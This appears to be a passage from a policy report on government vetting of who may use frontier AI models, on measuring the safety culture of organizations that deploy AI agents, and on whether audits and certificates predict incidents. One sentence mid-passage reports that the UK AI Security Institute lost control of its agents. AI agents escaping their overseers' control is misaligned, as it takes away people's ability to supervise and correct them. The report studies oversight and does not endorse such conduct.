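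There seems to have been no public announcement about the list in November or early December. The government may now be less involved in ordinary approvals than CNBC's sources expected in July. Under rules it published in October, Anthropic decides most applications for Mythos on its own and reviews only those for its highest tier with the government. OpenAI and Anthropic may still be privately clearing other customers with officials.

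### Voluntary in the order and in practice

The order and the reports of what happened differ on several points:

| Question | Executive order | Reported practice |
|---|---|---|
| Can a developer refuse? | Yes | Anthropic's models went offline under an export control order, and OpenAI restricted its release after a government request |
| Who selects the partners? | The developer and the government together | The government approves or rejects the developer's choices |
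| What are the criteria? | None, beyond the general purpose | None published |
| How long can restrictions last? | Up to 30 days of government access before partners get the model; no limit on the partners-only stage | 19 days offline for Anthropic's models, and two weeks of limited release for GPT-5.6 |
| Does a rejected organization get reasons or an appeal? | No provision for either | No published procedure |

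When Trump signed the order, the White House posted that it was not conducting oversight of AI models, according to King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* (2026). In July an official denied to CNBC that the government approves releases and said companies participate voluntarily.

This account is accurate about the order but leaves out the government's other powers. The order explicitly preserves agencies' existing legal authority, which includes the Commerce Department's authority over exports. After the department forced two of Anthropic's models offline, other developers had a strong reason to accept any request about customers. The law firm Ropes & Gray had warned in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) that companies could come to feel obliged to follow the voluntary scheme.

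The organizations on the list have even less influence over the process than the developers. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, could call the Commerce Secretary about GPT-5.6, but a hospital group that wanted to use the model would probably not know which official to ask.

### Reasons for letting the government choose

The government may know things about an applicant that an AI company cannot find out. Suppose an intelligence agency learns that a foreign spy has recruited an administrator at a power-grid software firm. The firm could pass every identity and security check Anthropic runs, but officials could keep it off the list without revealing what they know.

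Some critics of the framework accept a role for security officials. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, concedes that reviewing frontier models before release is reasonable, because governments have long done this for technologies with both civilian and military uses. A policy memo published by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) in *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) would also leave it to the NSA's director to make the final decision about which models are covered.

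Elected officials also have a better claim than a company to decide who gets a scarce and dangerous tool. Anthropic and OpenAI sell the models and may compete with the applicants. Voters can remove a government that chooses badly, but they can't judge choices they don't know about. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), 28 organizations, from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the liberal Center for American Progress, urged Trump in September to publish the framework, but accepted that he might need to withhold parts for national security. A law passed by Congress would have a stronger democratic basis than a private agreement between officials and companies.

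A single list could also be more consistent. At present, OpenAI might accept a firm that Anthropic has rejected, and a small firm has to apply to both. Even a flawed formal process may be better than case-by-case negotiation. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, preferred the order to the informal approach that preceded it, according to *Trump's AI E-(I)-O could let feds pick winners and losers* (Vigliarolo, 2026). The benefit depends on officials applying the same standard to everyone, and outsiders can't check that unless they know the standard.

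### Secret criteria

The administration's defenders justify the secrecy by citing national security and the likelihood that the framework will change. Chilson told The Daily Signal that there might be good reasons to classify the tests of a model, but "no good reason to hide how the program works".

De Mooy points out that export control officials have published the encryption strengths and computer speeds that trigger a review while keeping their methods of assessment classified. Officials could similarly tell companies what a trusted partner must do to protect a model without revealing what they know about hackers. Changes to the framework are also a weak reason for secrecy, since agencies often revise published rules.

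De Mooy would give a developer written notice of any restriction, including the evidence and reasoning behind it. The developer would also have a way to get the restriction lifted and could appeal to a different authority. Officials could redact the notice only where national security required it. A rejected customer should get similar treatment. If the hospital group learned that officials had turned it down because its contractors shared passwords, it could fix the problem and apply again. Without knowing the reason, it might spend money on the wrong improvement.

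### Political favor

Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute called the order a step in the right direction, but feared the government could use it against companies in any conflict with the administration. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology also warned against political or arbitrary punishment, according to WinBuzzer's *New Trump AI Executive Order Seeks Early Frontier Model Access* (2026).

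Anthropic's treatment makes this worry plausible, though it is weak evidence of favoritism. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has had a more contentious relationship with the administration than other AI executives, and the Pentagon had designated the company a national security risk after it raised concerns about the use of AI in war. Anthropic's models then went offline completely, while OpenAI could still serve about 20 customers. But the government restricted OpenAI too, and officials had grown concerned about Mythos after Anthropic itself warned of the model's hacking abilities. Either a fair process or a biased one could have led to these two decisions, and the public record has too little detail to show which did.

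The people who assess models may also be coming under more political influence. In November PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the Commerce Department's AI testing center, which is supposed to be independent, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. This is a reason to have someone outside the White House assess applicants, although it does not show that anyone changed a technical finding.

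### Allies and newcomers

A list drawn up in private tends to favor organizations that officials already know. The FAS memo gives the example of the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, which the US cybersecurity agency CISA set up in 2021 without clear membership criteria. Its first members were mostly large companies such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and AT&T. CISA's advisory committee later told the agency to explain how other organizations could join.

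The four-month-old firm in the running example would have the same difficulty, because it has no government contacts and can't prepare for criteria it has never seen. Stan (2026) makes a similar point about developers in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, noting that large companies had read the rules and most open-source developers had not.

The US government has also treated a close ally as an outsider. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to British government testers until it had taken steps to secure American systems, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes another reason for the US to go first: "Because they're American companies". Neither reported reason concerned the UK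 AI Security Institute's competence, so the request is not evidence that the institute was untrustworthy. The institute's loss of control over its agents in July would have been a good reason to examine its competence.

Organizations kept off the list may still get powerful AI elsewhere. Kimi K3, which the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released in July, matched or beat Fable and GPT-5.6 on at least one independent test. David Sacks, who co-leads Trump's council of technology advisers, warned that "the rest of the world won't play by our rules". A company that could not get an American model might choose a Chinese one, and the American government would then know less about how the company used AI.

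### When inclusion would be evidence of trustworthiness

The government could list an organization because it is trustworthy or because it needs protection, as many of Glasswing's members do. A rural hospital with few security staff might qualify only because it needs protection.

The FAS memo proposes four published criteria for trusted partners:

- The organization has an important role in critical infrastructure and a specific use for the model.
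- It can protect its access to the model.
- The public benefit matches the commercial advantage it would gain.
- It accepts responsibility for overseeing and logging its use.

The first and third criteria are about need and fairness. Only the second and fourth are about trustworthiness, and accepting responsibility for oversight is weaker evidence of it than a record of carrying out oversight. The memo also recommends periodic reassessment and says that a commercial relationship with the developer should not be the reason for selection. It estimates that the criteria would cost $2.5 million to draft and less than $1 million a year to maintain, far less than the $30 million to $75 million that its separate proposal for independent tests of models would cost in the first year.

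How much inclusion reveals depends on how often the selectors reject careless applicants. Suppose half of all applicants supervise their agents carefully:

| Method of selection | Careful applicants accepted | Careless applicants accepted | Careful share of the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance alone | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Brief check of documents | 90% | 60% | 60% |
| Inspection of how staff supervise agents | 90% | 10% | 90% |

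In the first row, being on the list doesn't indicate how careful an organization is, because the share of careful organizations is the same on the list as among all applicants. The figures are illustrative, and nobody outside the government can currently tell which row is closest to the real list.

An authority that wanted to rely on the list would therefore need to know what the selectors had checked and how many applicants they had rejected. De Mooy recommends that the government publish annual statistics on how many models it reviews and with what results. It could publish the same figures for organizations. The government would also need to remove organizations whose controls had failed and reassess the rest when a more capable model arrived.

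An organization may be competent at one kind of work but not another, so even a well-run list would justify permissions only for the work its assessors had tested. For example, the hospital group's place on a cybersecurity list should not loosen the limit on its appointments agent.

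## Measuring an organization's safety culture

An inspector who visits the hospital group can see whether someone reads the agent's log that day, but can't easily find out what staff do on a busy Friday when no inspector is there. That depends largely on the group's safety culture, the shared habits and priorities that shape how an organization treats risk in practice. The International Atomic Energy Agency introduced the term after the 1986 Chernobyl accident, and researchers have since tried to measure safety culture in power plants, factories, oil rigs and hospitals. An authority could use the same methods on organizations that deploy AI agents, provided the scores correlate with later failures.

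### Culture and climate

Safety culture includes beliefs that staff may never put into words. Safety climate is narrower and easier to measure. *Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010) defines it as employees' perceptions of their organization's safety policies, procedures and practices. A questionnaire measures the climate when staff fill it in, and an accident or a new manager may change the answers within months. Many researchers use the two terms interchangeably, so a "safety culture survey" usually measures climate.

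Employees' perceptions matter because a firm may not follow its written rules. Zohar and Luria (2005) distinguish the policies an organization enacts from those it formally declares, and treat the enacted ones as signs of its true priorities. Suppose the new firm adopts a rule that someone must read the agent's log every day, and its founder then praises an employee who skipped the log to finish a sales demonstration. Employees would know that skipping the log for a sale is acceptable, which an authority could not learn from the rulebook.

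### How assessors measure it

The most common method is a staff questionnaire. Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014), in *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance*, used one with 60 statements on nine topics at American nuclear plants. The right-hand column below adapts four of the topics to an organization that deploys an agent:

| Topic | Statement in the nuclear survey | Possible statement for an agent's deployer |
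|---|---|---|
| Priority of safety | "At this station, nuclear safety takes priority over production goals" | We would pause the agent before we would skip a daily review |
| Questioning attitude | "Personnel promptly identify and report conditions that can affect nuclear safety" | When the agent does something odd, someone looks into it that day |
| Willingness to raise concerns | Staff are not afraid to report their own mistakes to a supervisor | I could tell my manager that I had approved a renewal without reading it |
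| Management commitment | The station routinely rewards people who report safety issues | Managers thank people who find errors in the agent's work |

Staff rate each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), or answer "don't know". Researchers reverse the answers to any negative statements, such as "I sometimes approve renewals without reading them", so that a 2 counts as a 6. They then average the answers for each topic and for the whole site. The average nuclear score was 5.61, between "somewhat agree" and "agree". Morrow and colleagues note that nobody has established what score counts as healthy.

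Survey statements about personal responsibility for safety reveal very little. Most respondents at the nuclear plants strongly agreed, for example, that it was their job to raise concerns, and answers on this topic had the weakest links to how the plants performed. An authority would learn more by asking people what their colleagues and managers do.

Small organizations are difficult to survey accurately. The published statistics imply that only about 6 percent of the variation in individual answers came from differences between nuclear sites, and the rest from differences between people at the same site. With an average of 46 respondents per site, the overall score had a reliability of about 0.73, where 1 is perfect and researchers usually want at least 0.70. If answers varied in the same way among AI deployers, a survey of the new firm's 12 employees would have a reliability of only about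 0.41.

Interviews can explain why employees answered a questionnaire as they did. In *When Technology Isn't Enough*, Bach, Pedersen and colleagues (2025) used both methods to study cybersecurity culture at DNV, a risk-management company based in Norway. They looked at two countries, one where staff had generally done well at spotting the company's fake phishing emails and one where they had done badly. The survey had 62 scored items, and 30 employees also gave interviews.

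The two countries' overall scores were similar, so the survey did little to explain the gap in phishing results. The interviews and other details were more informative. Few employees knew what the security policies contained or where to find them, and people who reported concerns were often unsure whether anyone had followed up. In the country with the worse phishing record, only 30 percent of staff answered the survey, compared with 67 percent in the other. Staff in the low-response country had a policy against links in emails, and some thought the survey invitation was a phishing attempt. A low response rate may therefore partly reflect caution, even if it looks like indifference.

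Assessors can also observe work and review documents. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) strengthened its search for cultural weaknesses after damage to a reactor vessel was discovered at the Davis-Besse plant in 2002, according to the NRC's *Safety Culture and Nuclear Reactors*. When inspectors find a fault, they may record a wider cause. For example, they may attribute maintenance done without an approved work order to poor control of work across the plant. Under the rules that Morrow and colleagues describe, four findings with the same cause within 12 months formed a theme, and the NRC then considered whether the plant was doing enough about it. An authority could treat an agent's errors similarly. If clinicians at the hospital group had approved four wrong renewals, each within two seconds, rushed approval would probably be a habit rather than a lapse.

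Behavioral traces are records that staff leave as they work, such as near-miss reports, shutdowns of the agent and the time they spend on each approval. These records are harder to fake than survey answers but easy to misread. Beus and colleagues cite a US government audit suggesting that up to two-thirds of workplace injuries go unreported, partly because employees fear discipline or the loss of incentives. If the hospital group's staff report 30 near misses a month and the new firm's report none, the most likely explanation is that nobody at the firm is looking for them. Planted errors give a fairer comparison because the auditor knows how many there were. The auditor can count both how many errors staff caught and how many they reported. Reports matter because an employee who quietly corrects an error doesn't warn colleagues who may meet it again.

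### How well scores track safety

Many researchers hoped that safety climate surveys would give early warning of accidents. But in 2004 Cooper and Phillips wrote in *Exploratory analysis of the safety climate and safety behavior relationship* that researchers had struggled for 25 years to show a link between climate and safety performance.

The nuclear study is one of the better tests because it covered almost a whole industry. Morrow and Barnes worked at the NRC, and Koves at the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body. In the summer of 2010, the survey went to 6,333 randomly chosen workers and long-term contractors, and 2,876 gave usable answers. These respondents came from 63 sites, 97 percent of those operating in the country. The researchers compared each site's average survey score with its record in the same year and the next.

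The table gives some of the correlations with the overall score. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and a negative one here means sites with higher scores tended to have fewer problems. An asterisk marks a result that was not statistically significant.

| Problem | Same year (2010) | Next year (2011) |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned reactor shutdowns | −0.37 | −0.27 |
| Events caused by human error | −0.36 | −0.22* |
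| Chemical impurities in plant systems | −0.27 | −0.45 |
| Safety complaints to the NRC | −0.21* | −0.36 |
| Closer oversight by the NRC | −0.23* | −0.30 |
| Production lost to unplanned events | −0.11* | −0.31 |
| Worker accidents | 0.01* | −0.25* |

Chance probably doesn't explain the whole pattern. The researchers tested the overall score against 11 measures in each of two years, and 13 of the 22 correlations were significant, whereas chance alone would produce about one.

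The relationship is modest, though. With a correlation of −0.30, about 60 percent of sites in the lower-scoring half would have more problems than the typical site, as would about 40 percent in the higher-scoring half. Some of the measures also overlap with culture, because the NRC bases its level of oversight partly on inspections, and its inspectors look for cultural weaknesses. Shutdowns and chemical impurities are better evidence because they depend less on an inspector's opinion.

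Worker accidents had no significant link to the score in either year. This is a reason for an authority to be cautious about using whatever safety record an organization already has, because a hospital where few employees slip or strain their backs may still supervise an AI agent badly.

Studies in other industries have found broadly similar results. *Workplace Safety*, a 2009 meta-analysis by Christian, Bradley-Geist and colleagues, found a correlation of −0.39 between a work group's average climate score and its accidents and injuries, across 13 samples with 421 groups. For individuals the correlation was only −0.14, across 27 samples with 27,639 people. A night shift's average view of how careful the hospital is would therefore be a better predictor of accidents than one clinician's view.

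Christian and colleagues also found that people who knew more about safety behaved more safely, with a correlation of 0.61, but safety knowledge had no significant link to accidents. Only three samples tested the link to accidents, so the evidence is weak. Still, it is a reason to be wary of giving much credit for training certificates.

### When the injuries come first

In many of these studies, researchers measured climate after the injuries had happened. The results are hard to interpret because an injury can change how people see their workplace. If the hospital group's agent sent a patient the wrong drug in March, staff would probably rate the group lower in April. The low score would be a reaction to the incident, and an authority that already knew about the incident would learn little from it.

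Beus and colleagues examined separately how well injuries predict later safety climate and how well climate predicts later injuries, leaving out studies in which the order was unclear. Past injuries had a correlation of −0.29 with a group's later climate, based on 10 results, and climate had a correlation of −0.24 with later injuries, based on 11. Injuries were therefore the slightly better predictor, but Beus and colleagues call the difference very small, and the margins of error overlap widely. An earlier meta-analysis by Clarke found that climate was the better predictor, though it mixed studies of individuals with studies of groups.

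Influence probably runs both ways. The −0.24 correlation matters more for a scheme of permissions, because an authority has to decide before the next incident happens. The relationship may be weaker than that in some settings. The results varied so much that the true correlation in a given setting could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.65 to 0.18, including zero.

The survey questions about managers' commitment to safety did better. Employees' views of that commitment had a correlation of −0.30 with later injuries, with a plausible range of −0.41 to −0.18, which excluded zero. An authority that could ask the new firm's employees about only one topic should probably ask how committed the founder is to safety.

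Scores also go out of date. Beus and colleagues found that climate predicted injuries less well when researchers counted them over a longer period. Studies that followed the same workplaces found something similar. Morrow and colleagues describe research on 13 offshore oil and gas installations in which the links were much weaker in the second year. They also describe a five-year study of hospital staff by Neal and Griffin. A group's climate predicted its members' motivation to work safely, which then influenced their behavior, and behavior predicted the next year's accidents. Climate did not predict those accidents directly.

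This is a reason to measure the behavior itself wherever possible. An authority can't easily watch how every factory worker lifts a box, but an agent's software can record how long a clinician had each renewal open before approving it.

### Grades for AI companies

Several groups now grade AI companies on safety. One is the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, whose *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine developers. The institute collected evidence up to June 3, 2026 on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. Seven outside experts then gave the companies letter grades in the domains they knew best.

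| Company | Overall grade | Governance and accountability | Answered the institute's survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C− | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | D− | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | No |
| xAI | F | F | No |
| DeepSeek | F | F | No |
| Mistral | F | F | No |

For the survey in the last column, the institute sent each company 35 questions, many of them about its whistleblowing policy, and the company answered on its own behalf. It was not a climate survey, which would ask employees themselves whether they feel free to complain.

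Whether employees feel they can safely report concerns is an indicator much closer to culture. The evidence for it includes leaders' behavior, past incidents and third-party accounts. Meta illustrates why this is worth checking separately from written policy. Reviewers thought its whistleblowing policy was reasonable on paper, but said the company had undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. In Zohar and Luria's terms, Meta's enacted policy differed from its declared policy.

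The reporting culture indicator has little effect on a company's overall grade. It is one of four indicators in its domain, and the overall grade is the average of six domains. Reviewers chose their own weights, but if a reviewer weighted the four indicators equally, reporting culture would account for about 4 percent of the overall grade. Raising a company from F to A on reporting culture would then add about 0.17 points to its overall grade. For comparison, Anthropic scored 2.66 overall and OpenAI 2.28.

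The index covers more than written policy, such as the results of safety tests on models and the companies' records on serious incidents. But most of its evidence is public, and the institute acknowledges that it can't verify many company claims and may undervalue safety culture because it is hard to measure. Some indicators are also only loosely related to how carefully a company works, such as whether it answered the institute's survey or endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe.

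*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the study that gave Amazon 25 percent for its policy on pausing development, mainly assesses written policy. Researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria. Anthropic came first with 34 percent, Cohere last with 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that copied the best practice from each of its peers would have scored 54 percent.

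Risk culture is one of six governance topics in that study, along with others such as board oversight and transparency. But the researchers scored what companies had documented, and they warn that documents may not reflect practice. A promise to protect employees who speak up can therefore earn points even if no employee would dare to rely on it. The Future of Life Institute's grades are also not independent of SaferAI's, because the institute used SaferAI's criteria and evidence for its own domain on safety frameworks. Doing well in both is therefore only slightly better evidence than doing well in one.

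It would be hard to test whether either set of grades predicts incidents. With nine companies, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.67 to be statistically significant, and none of the nuclear correlations with the overall score was stronger than 0.45. Detecting a correlation of 0.30 reliably would take about 85 companies. There are fewer frontier developers than that, but thousands of hospitals, banks and software firms deploy agents, so researchers could run such a study on deployers.

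The grades currently cover almost no organizations that only deploy AI. If the hospital group and the new firm both used a model from Anthropic, the top-ranked company in each assessment, neither assessment would help an authority tell them apart.

### A tool or a warning sign

If a good safety culture earned an organization more autonomy for its AI agents, many organizations would try to acquire one. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) draw on research into disasters such as Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* to argue that culture grows out of an organization's history, incentives and distribution of power, so managers can't simply install it. A good culture makes it acceptable for a junior pilot to overrule a senior one, but the junior pilot still has to do it, and the airline has to accept the consequences.

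Safety practices can fail when an organization adopts only their form. In experiments, appointing a devil's advocate had limited effects if the rest of the team knew the dissent was an exercise. Paperwork can become a ritual that nobody uses to make decisions. Before the *Challenger* launch, engineers warned that cold weather raised the risk of failure, but NASA launched anyway. A safety-climate survey of those engineers might still have found that they felt free to speak.

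Kroll and colleagues put more weight on commitments that an organization makes before it is under pressure. Large technology companies often set a limit on how unreliable a service may become before its engineers must delay new features. Executives can usually override the limit, but the process is deliberately burdensome and requires a written review. The hospital group could adopt a similar rule, under which a missed daily review stops the agent from renewing prescriptions and only the chief executive can restart it early, with a written explanation to the board. An authority can check whether the group followed such a rule much more easily than whether it has the right values.

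This argument is persuasive against buying a culture program to reduce accidents, but much weaker against measuring culture, because a low score can still be a sign of trouble even if nobody knows how to raise it directly. In the nuclear study, the link between low scores and closer oversight became significant only in the year after the survey. Morrow and colleagues suggest that a low score may reveal growing problems before the regulator has to respond. The two correlations, −0.23 and −0.30, are too close together to establish this, and a single survey can't show that culture caused anything.

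A score probably loses some of its value once people have a reason to raise it. Bach and colleagues promised DNV's staff that nobody would use the answers to evaluate them or their units. An authority that tied permissions to the score could not make that promise. If three of the new firm's 12 employees changed all their answers from 4 to 7 to help the company, its average would rise by 0.75 points. Employees whose jobs depend on the agent might do this without being asked.

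The correlations are also too weak for a high score alone to justify looser limits. Suppose an authority surveys 200 deployers, and scores based on honest answers have a correlation of −0.30 with later incidents. If scores and incidents both follow a bell curve, about 13 of the 40 lowest scorers would later be among the 40 deployers with the most incidents, compared with 8 in a random group of 40. That difference would help the authority decide whom to inspect first. But about 4 of the 40 highest scorers would also be among the worst 40, and an authority that loosened limits based on the survey alone would give those four more freedom. It should ask high scorers to pass the test with planted errors as well.

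## Whether audits and certificates predict incidents

Suppose an auditor passes the hospital group and fails the new firm, and the group then has fewer incidents over the next two years. The auditor may have noticed an existing difference, or the audit may have pushed the group to improve. If auditors can tell careful organizations from careless ones, an authority can reasonably give more freedom to those that pass. If audits mainly make organizations improve, the authority should audit everyone, but it may learn little from a pass about who deserves a looser limit.

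An audit result that predicts incidents today may stop predicting them once passing gives an organization more freedom, because some organizations will learn to pass without becoming more careful. Nobody has yet published a dataset that links audits of AI deployers to later AI incidents, so the best evidence comes from factories, hospitals, banks and computer networks.

### Safety certificates and injuries

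OHSAS 18001 was an international standard for managing workplace safety, and the basis for the current one, ISO 45001. To be certified, a company had to put certain processes in place but did not have to show a low injury rate. *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) tested whether certified workplaces were safer by combining records from some of the world's largest certification bodies with US government injury data for 1995 to 2016.

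Workplaces that sought the certificate already had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable ones, and they improved further afterwards. Viswanathan and colleagues matched certified workplaces with similar uncertified ones and compared how each group changed. They estimate that certification cut the total number of injuries and illnesses by 20 percent. However, matching can't rule out every other explanation. For example, a new manager might seek a certificate and also make changes that would have reduced injuries without one.

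Other studies are less consistent. In *OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance*, Lo, Pagell and colleagues (2014) found that safety improved after certification at 211 listed US manufacturers, especially those with complex, tightly linked operations. But among 5,147 Spanish firms, certification was only loosely related to accident rates, and it was more common in industries with worse accident records. An authority that compared certified and uncertified firms there without accounting for industry might wrongly conclude that certification causes accidents.

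Two studies from Ontario found benefits in different industries. Macpherson and colleagues matched 346 firms that earned a safety certificate with 310 that did not. Injuries serious enough to keep someone off work fell 28 percent more at the certified firms, but the researchers found no effect outside construction or in small firms. *Evaluating a new voluntary occupational health and safety management system program* (2026) followed 1,680 firms in a different program for four years. Manufacturers in the program had 19 percent fewer such injuries than similar firms outside it, not counting COVID-19 claims. The study found no apparent benefit in construction, healthcare or small firms.

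The Ontario results give an authority little reason to expect much from certifying the hospital group, which is in healthcare, or the new firm, which has a dozen employees. These studies also counted injuries to workers, and a certificate may predict some kinds of failure better than others. The nuclear culture scores, for example, correlated with reactor shutdowns but not with worker accidents.

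### Accreditation and deaths in hospitals

American hospitals must pass an inspection to be paid by Medicare, the public insurance program for older people. They can pay a private accreditor, usually The Joint Commission, or have a state agency review them. *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, 2018) compared 3,337 accredited hospitals with 1,063 that chose state review. The study used about 4.2 million admissions of patients aged 65 or over, and adjusted for the patients' illnesses and the hospitals' size, location and teaching status.

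| Outcome | Accredited | State-reviewed | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths within 30 days, 15 medical conditions | 10.2% | 10.6% | No |
| Deaths within 30 days, six kinds of surgery | 2.4% | 2.4% | No |
| Readmissions within 30 days, medical conditions | 22.4% | 23.2% | Yes |
| Readmissions within 30 days, surgery | 15.9% | 15.6% | No |
| Patients' rating, out of five stars | 3.2 | 3.4 | Yes |

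The difference in medical deaths met the usual threshold for statistical significance, but not the stricter one Lam and colleagues set because they were testing several outcomes. Even if the difference is real, it is small. Patients rated the hospitals without accreditation somewhat higher.

The study by Lam and colleagues is weaker evidence against audits than it looks, because inspectors visited both groups of hospitals. They note that a hospital under state review can expect an unannounced inspection every year, while accreditors must visit only once every three years. The study therefore compares two kinds of inspection and can't show what would happen to a hospital that nobody inspected.

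Pellegrini (2019), in *Study on value of accreditation falls flat on methodology, patient focus*, criticizes a study of accreditation, arguing that researchers should measure the outcomes accreditation is designed to improve. He cites a review of 170 studies in which 135 favored accreditation or certification and only four were negative. This count gives weak and strong studies equal weight, and researchers may be less likely to publish disappointing results. *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, a systematic review, separately examines studies of patient outcomes. Fifteen found better outcomes with accreditation and five did not. The favorable results on deaths came from only two schemes, The Joint Commission's and a Danish one.

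In some of the studies in that review, patients at hospitals that complied closely with the accreditor's standards had significantly lower mortality than patients at hospitals with low compliance. The detailed results of an audit may therefore predict more than the certificate does, since an organization that barely passed gets the same certificate as one that passed easily. An authority should ask to see the full audit report.

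The choice between established accreditors may matter less. *Hospital Accreditation Type and Patient Safety Outcomes* compared hospitals accredited by The Joint Commission with those accredited by DNV. Only one of 24 outcomes differed significantly, and chance alone would produce about one.

### Bank ratings and failures

American bank supervisors have long based their treatment of a bank partly on an assessment of the whole organization. After an examination, they rate the bank from 1 (sound) to 5 (at serious risk of failing) on a scale called CAMELS, which covers its capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. A bank with a good rating usually pays less for deposit insurance, and a small bank with a good rating can go longer between examinations.

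The ratings help to predict failures, but they go out of date. *Predicting Bank Failures* (Cole and Gunther, 1998) compared them with a statistical model based on banks' quarterly accounts. Once a rating was more than two quarters old, the model usually better predicted whether the bank would survive. *Supervisory Information and the Frequency of Bank Examinations* (Hirtle and Lopez, 1999) found that examiners' confidential information remained useful for longer, between 6 and 12 quarters. Both findings can be right, because an old rating may be less accurate than recent accounts and still add information to them.

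Supervisors may also notice problems but lower the rating too late. Silicon Valley Bank kept a satisfactory overall rating for years while it grew rapidly. When it failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's review. An authority that looked only at the overall rating would have missed most of the warning signs.

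An audit of an AI deployer can go out of date even faster, because the deployer can switch to a new model in a day. The closest equivalent to a bank's quarterly accounts would be a regular feed of data from the agent's logs, which the authority could use to decide when to audit again.

### Forecasting breaches from outside

Computer security has some of the best evidence that outsiders can predict which organizations will have incidents. In *Cloudy with a Chance of Breach* (2015), Liu, Sarabi and colleagues made such forecasts from 258 measurements of each organization's network, collected without the organization's cooperation. Some measurements recorded poor maintenance, such as invalid security certificates and badly configured mail servers. Most tracked how much spam, phishing and hostile scanning came from the network. Such traffic suggests that someone has already taken over some of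 the network's machines.

A model trained on reported incidents from 2013 and early 2014 and tested on later ones flagged about 90 percent of the organizations that went on to have a reported incident and about 10 percent of the others. For the largest set of incidents, it forecast about as well up to a year ahead as one month ahead.

When the model used only one group of measurements, the most useful group described how an organization's malicious traffic changed over time. Victims tended to have longer bad periods, which suggests they were slow to clean up infected machines. Poor maintenance was the weakest predictor by itself. Liu and colleagues suggest that an organization's people and processes change more slowly than the threats it faces. For an AI deployer, a similar measure would be how long staff take to fix a known fault in an agent's permissions.

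Many small organizations can't be scored this way because they have no network of their own. The new firm, for example, would probably rent everything from a cloud company. In *Scoring the Unscorables*, Sarabi, Karir and Liu (2025) instead scored organizations by the technologies visible on their websites, such as publishing software and the versions of code libraries. At a false-alarm rate of 10 percent, their model caught 78 percent of the victims in a general database of incidents but only 60.5 percent of ransomware victims. They split the main dataset at random rather than by date, so this tests forecasting less directly.

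The model also did worse when Sarabi and colleagues trained it on one kind of incident and tested it on the other. When trained and tested on the general database, it had a 92.3 percent chance of scoring a random victim as riskier than a random non-victim. Training it on ransomware cases instead lowered that chance to 84.9 percent. Since the model lost accuracy between two kinds of cyberattack, an authority shouldn't assume that a good security score predicts how well staff supervise an agent that renews prescriptions.

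Companies already sell cybersecurity ratings based on outside measurement. *Risky Business* (Edwards, Jacobs and Forrest, 2019) uses 3.2 billion measurements of nearly 37,000 organizations from one of these companies, Bitsight. Outside measurement can therefore cover far more organizations than auditors could visit. Bitsight reports that the insurance broker Marsh McLennan found a significant correlation between its rating and incidents among the broker's clients from 2018 to 2021. Statistical significance doesn't show how strong the relationship is. But the incidents came from insurance notifications and claims, which are probably more complete than news reports because a client has to notify its insurer to get paid.

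*Supply Chain Characteristics as Predictors of Cyber Risk* (2022) cautions that such ratings miss much of what happens inside a company. For example, a scan of the hospital group's website would not show whether a clinician reads the agent's log.

### What a pass is worth

An accurate audit can still leave an authority with difficult decisions. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 organizations, 50 will have a serious incident next year. A strong audit flags 90 percent of those 50 and 10 percent of the other 950, about the same rates as Liu and colleagues achieved. A weaker audit flags 60 percent and 20 percent, respectively.

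| | Strong audit | Weaker audit |
|---|---|---|
| Organizations correctly flagged | 45 | 30 |
| Organizations wrongly flagged | 95 | 190 |
| Share of flagged organizations that have an incident | 32% | 14% |
| Organizations that pass | 860 | 780 |
| Share of passing organizations that have an incident | 0.6% | 2.6% |

Even with the strong audit, about two-thirds of the flagged organizations would have had no incident. That error rate is acceptable if a flag leads to a closer inspection, but harsh if it leads to a permanent refusal. The share of false flags grows as incidents become rarer. Liu and colleagues had data on roughly a thousand reported incidents and about 2.9 million networks. If their model scored all of those networks, it would flag about 290,000 organizations with no reported incident and 900 with one.

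Organizations that pass the weaker audit have roughly half the risk, 2.6 percent rather than 5 percent, so an authority might give them a looser autonomy limit. Suppose the looser limit makes each incident ten times worse, perhaps because the agent can renew thousands of prescriptions before anyone checks. Half as many incidents, each ten times as bad, would cause about five times as much harm.

The strong audit wouldn't fully offset this either. It cuts the risk to 0.58 percent, a little under one-eighth of the original, so if incidents were ten times worse, the expected harm per organization would still be about 16 percent higher than the average before the audit. Expected harm would stay at or below that average only if the looser limit made incidents at most 8.6 times worse after the strong audit, or at most about twice as bad after the weaker one.

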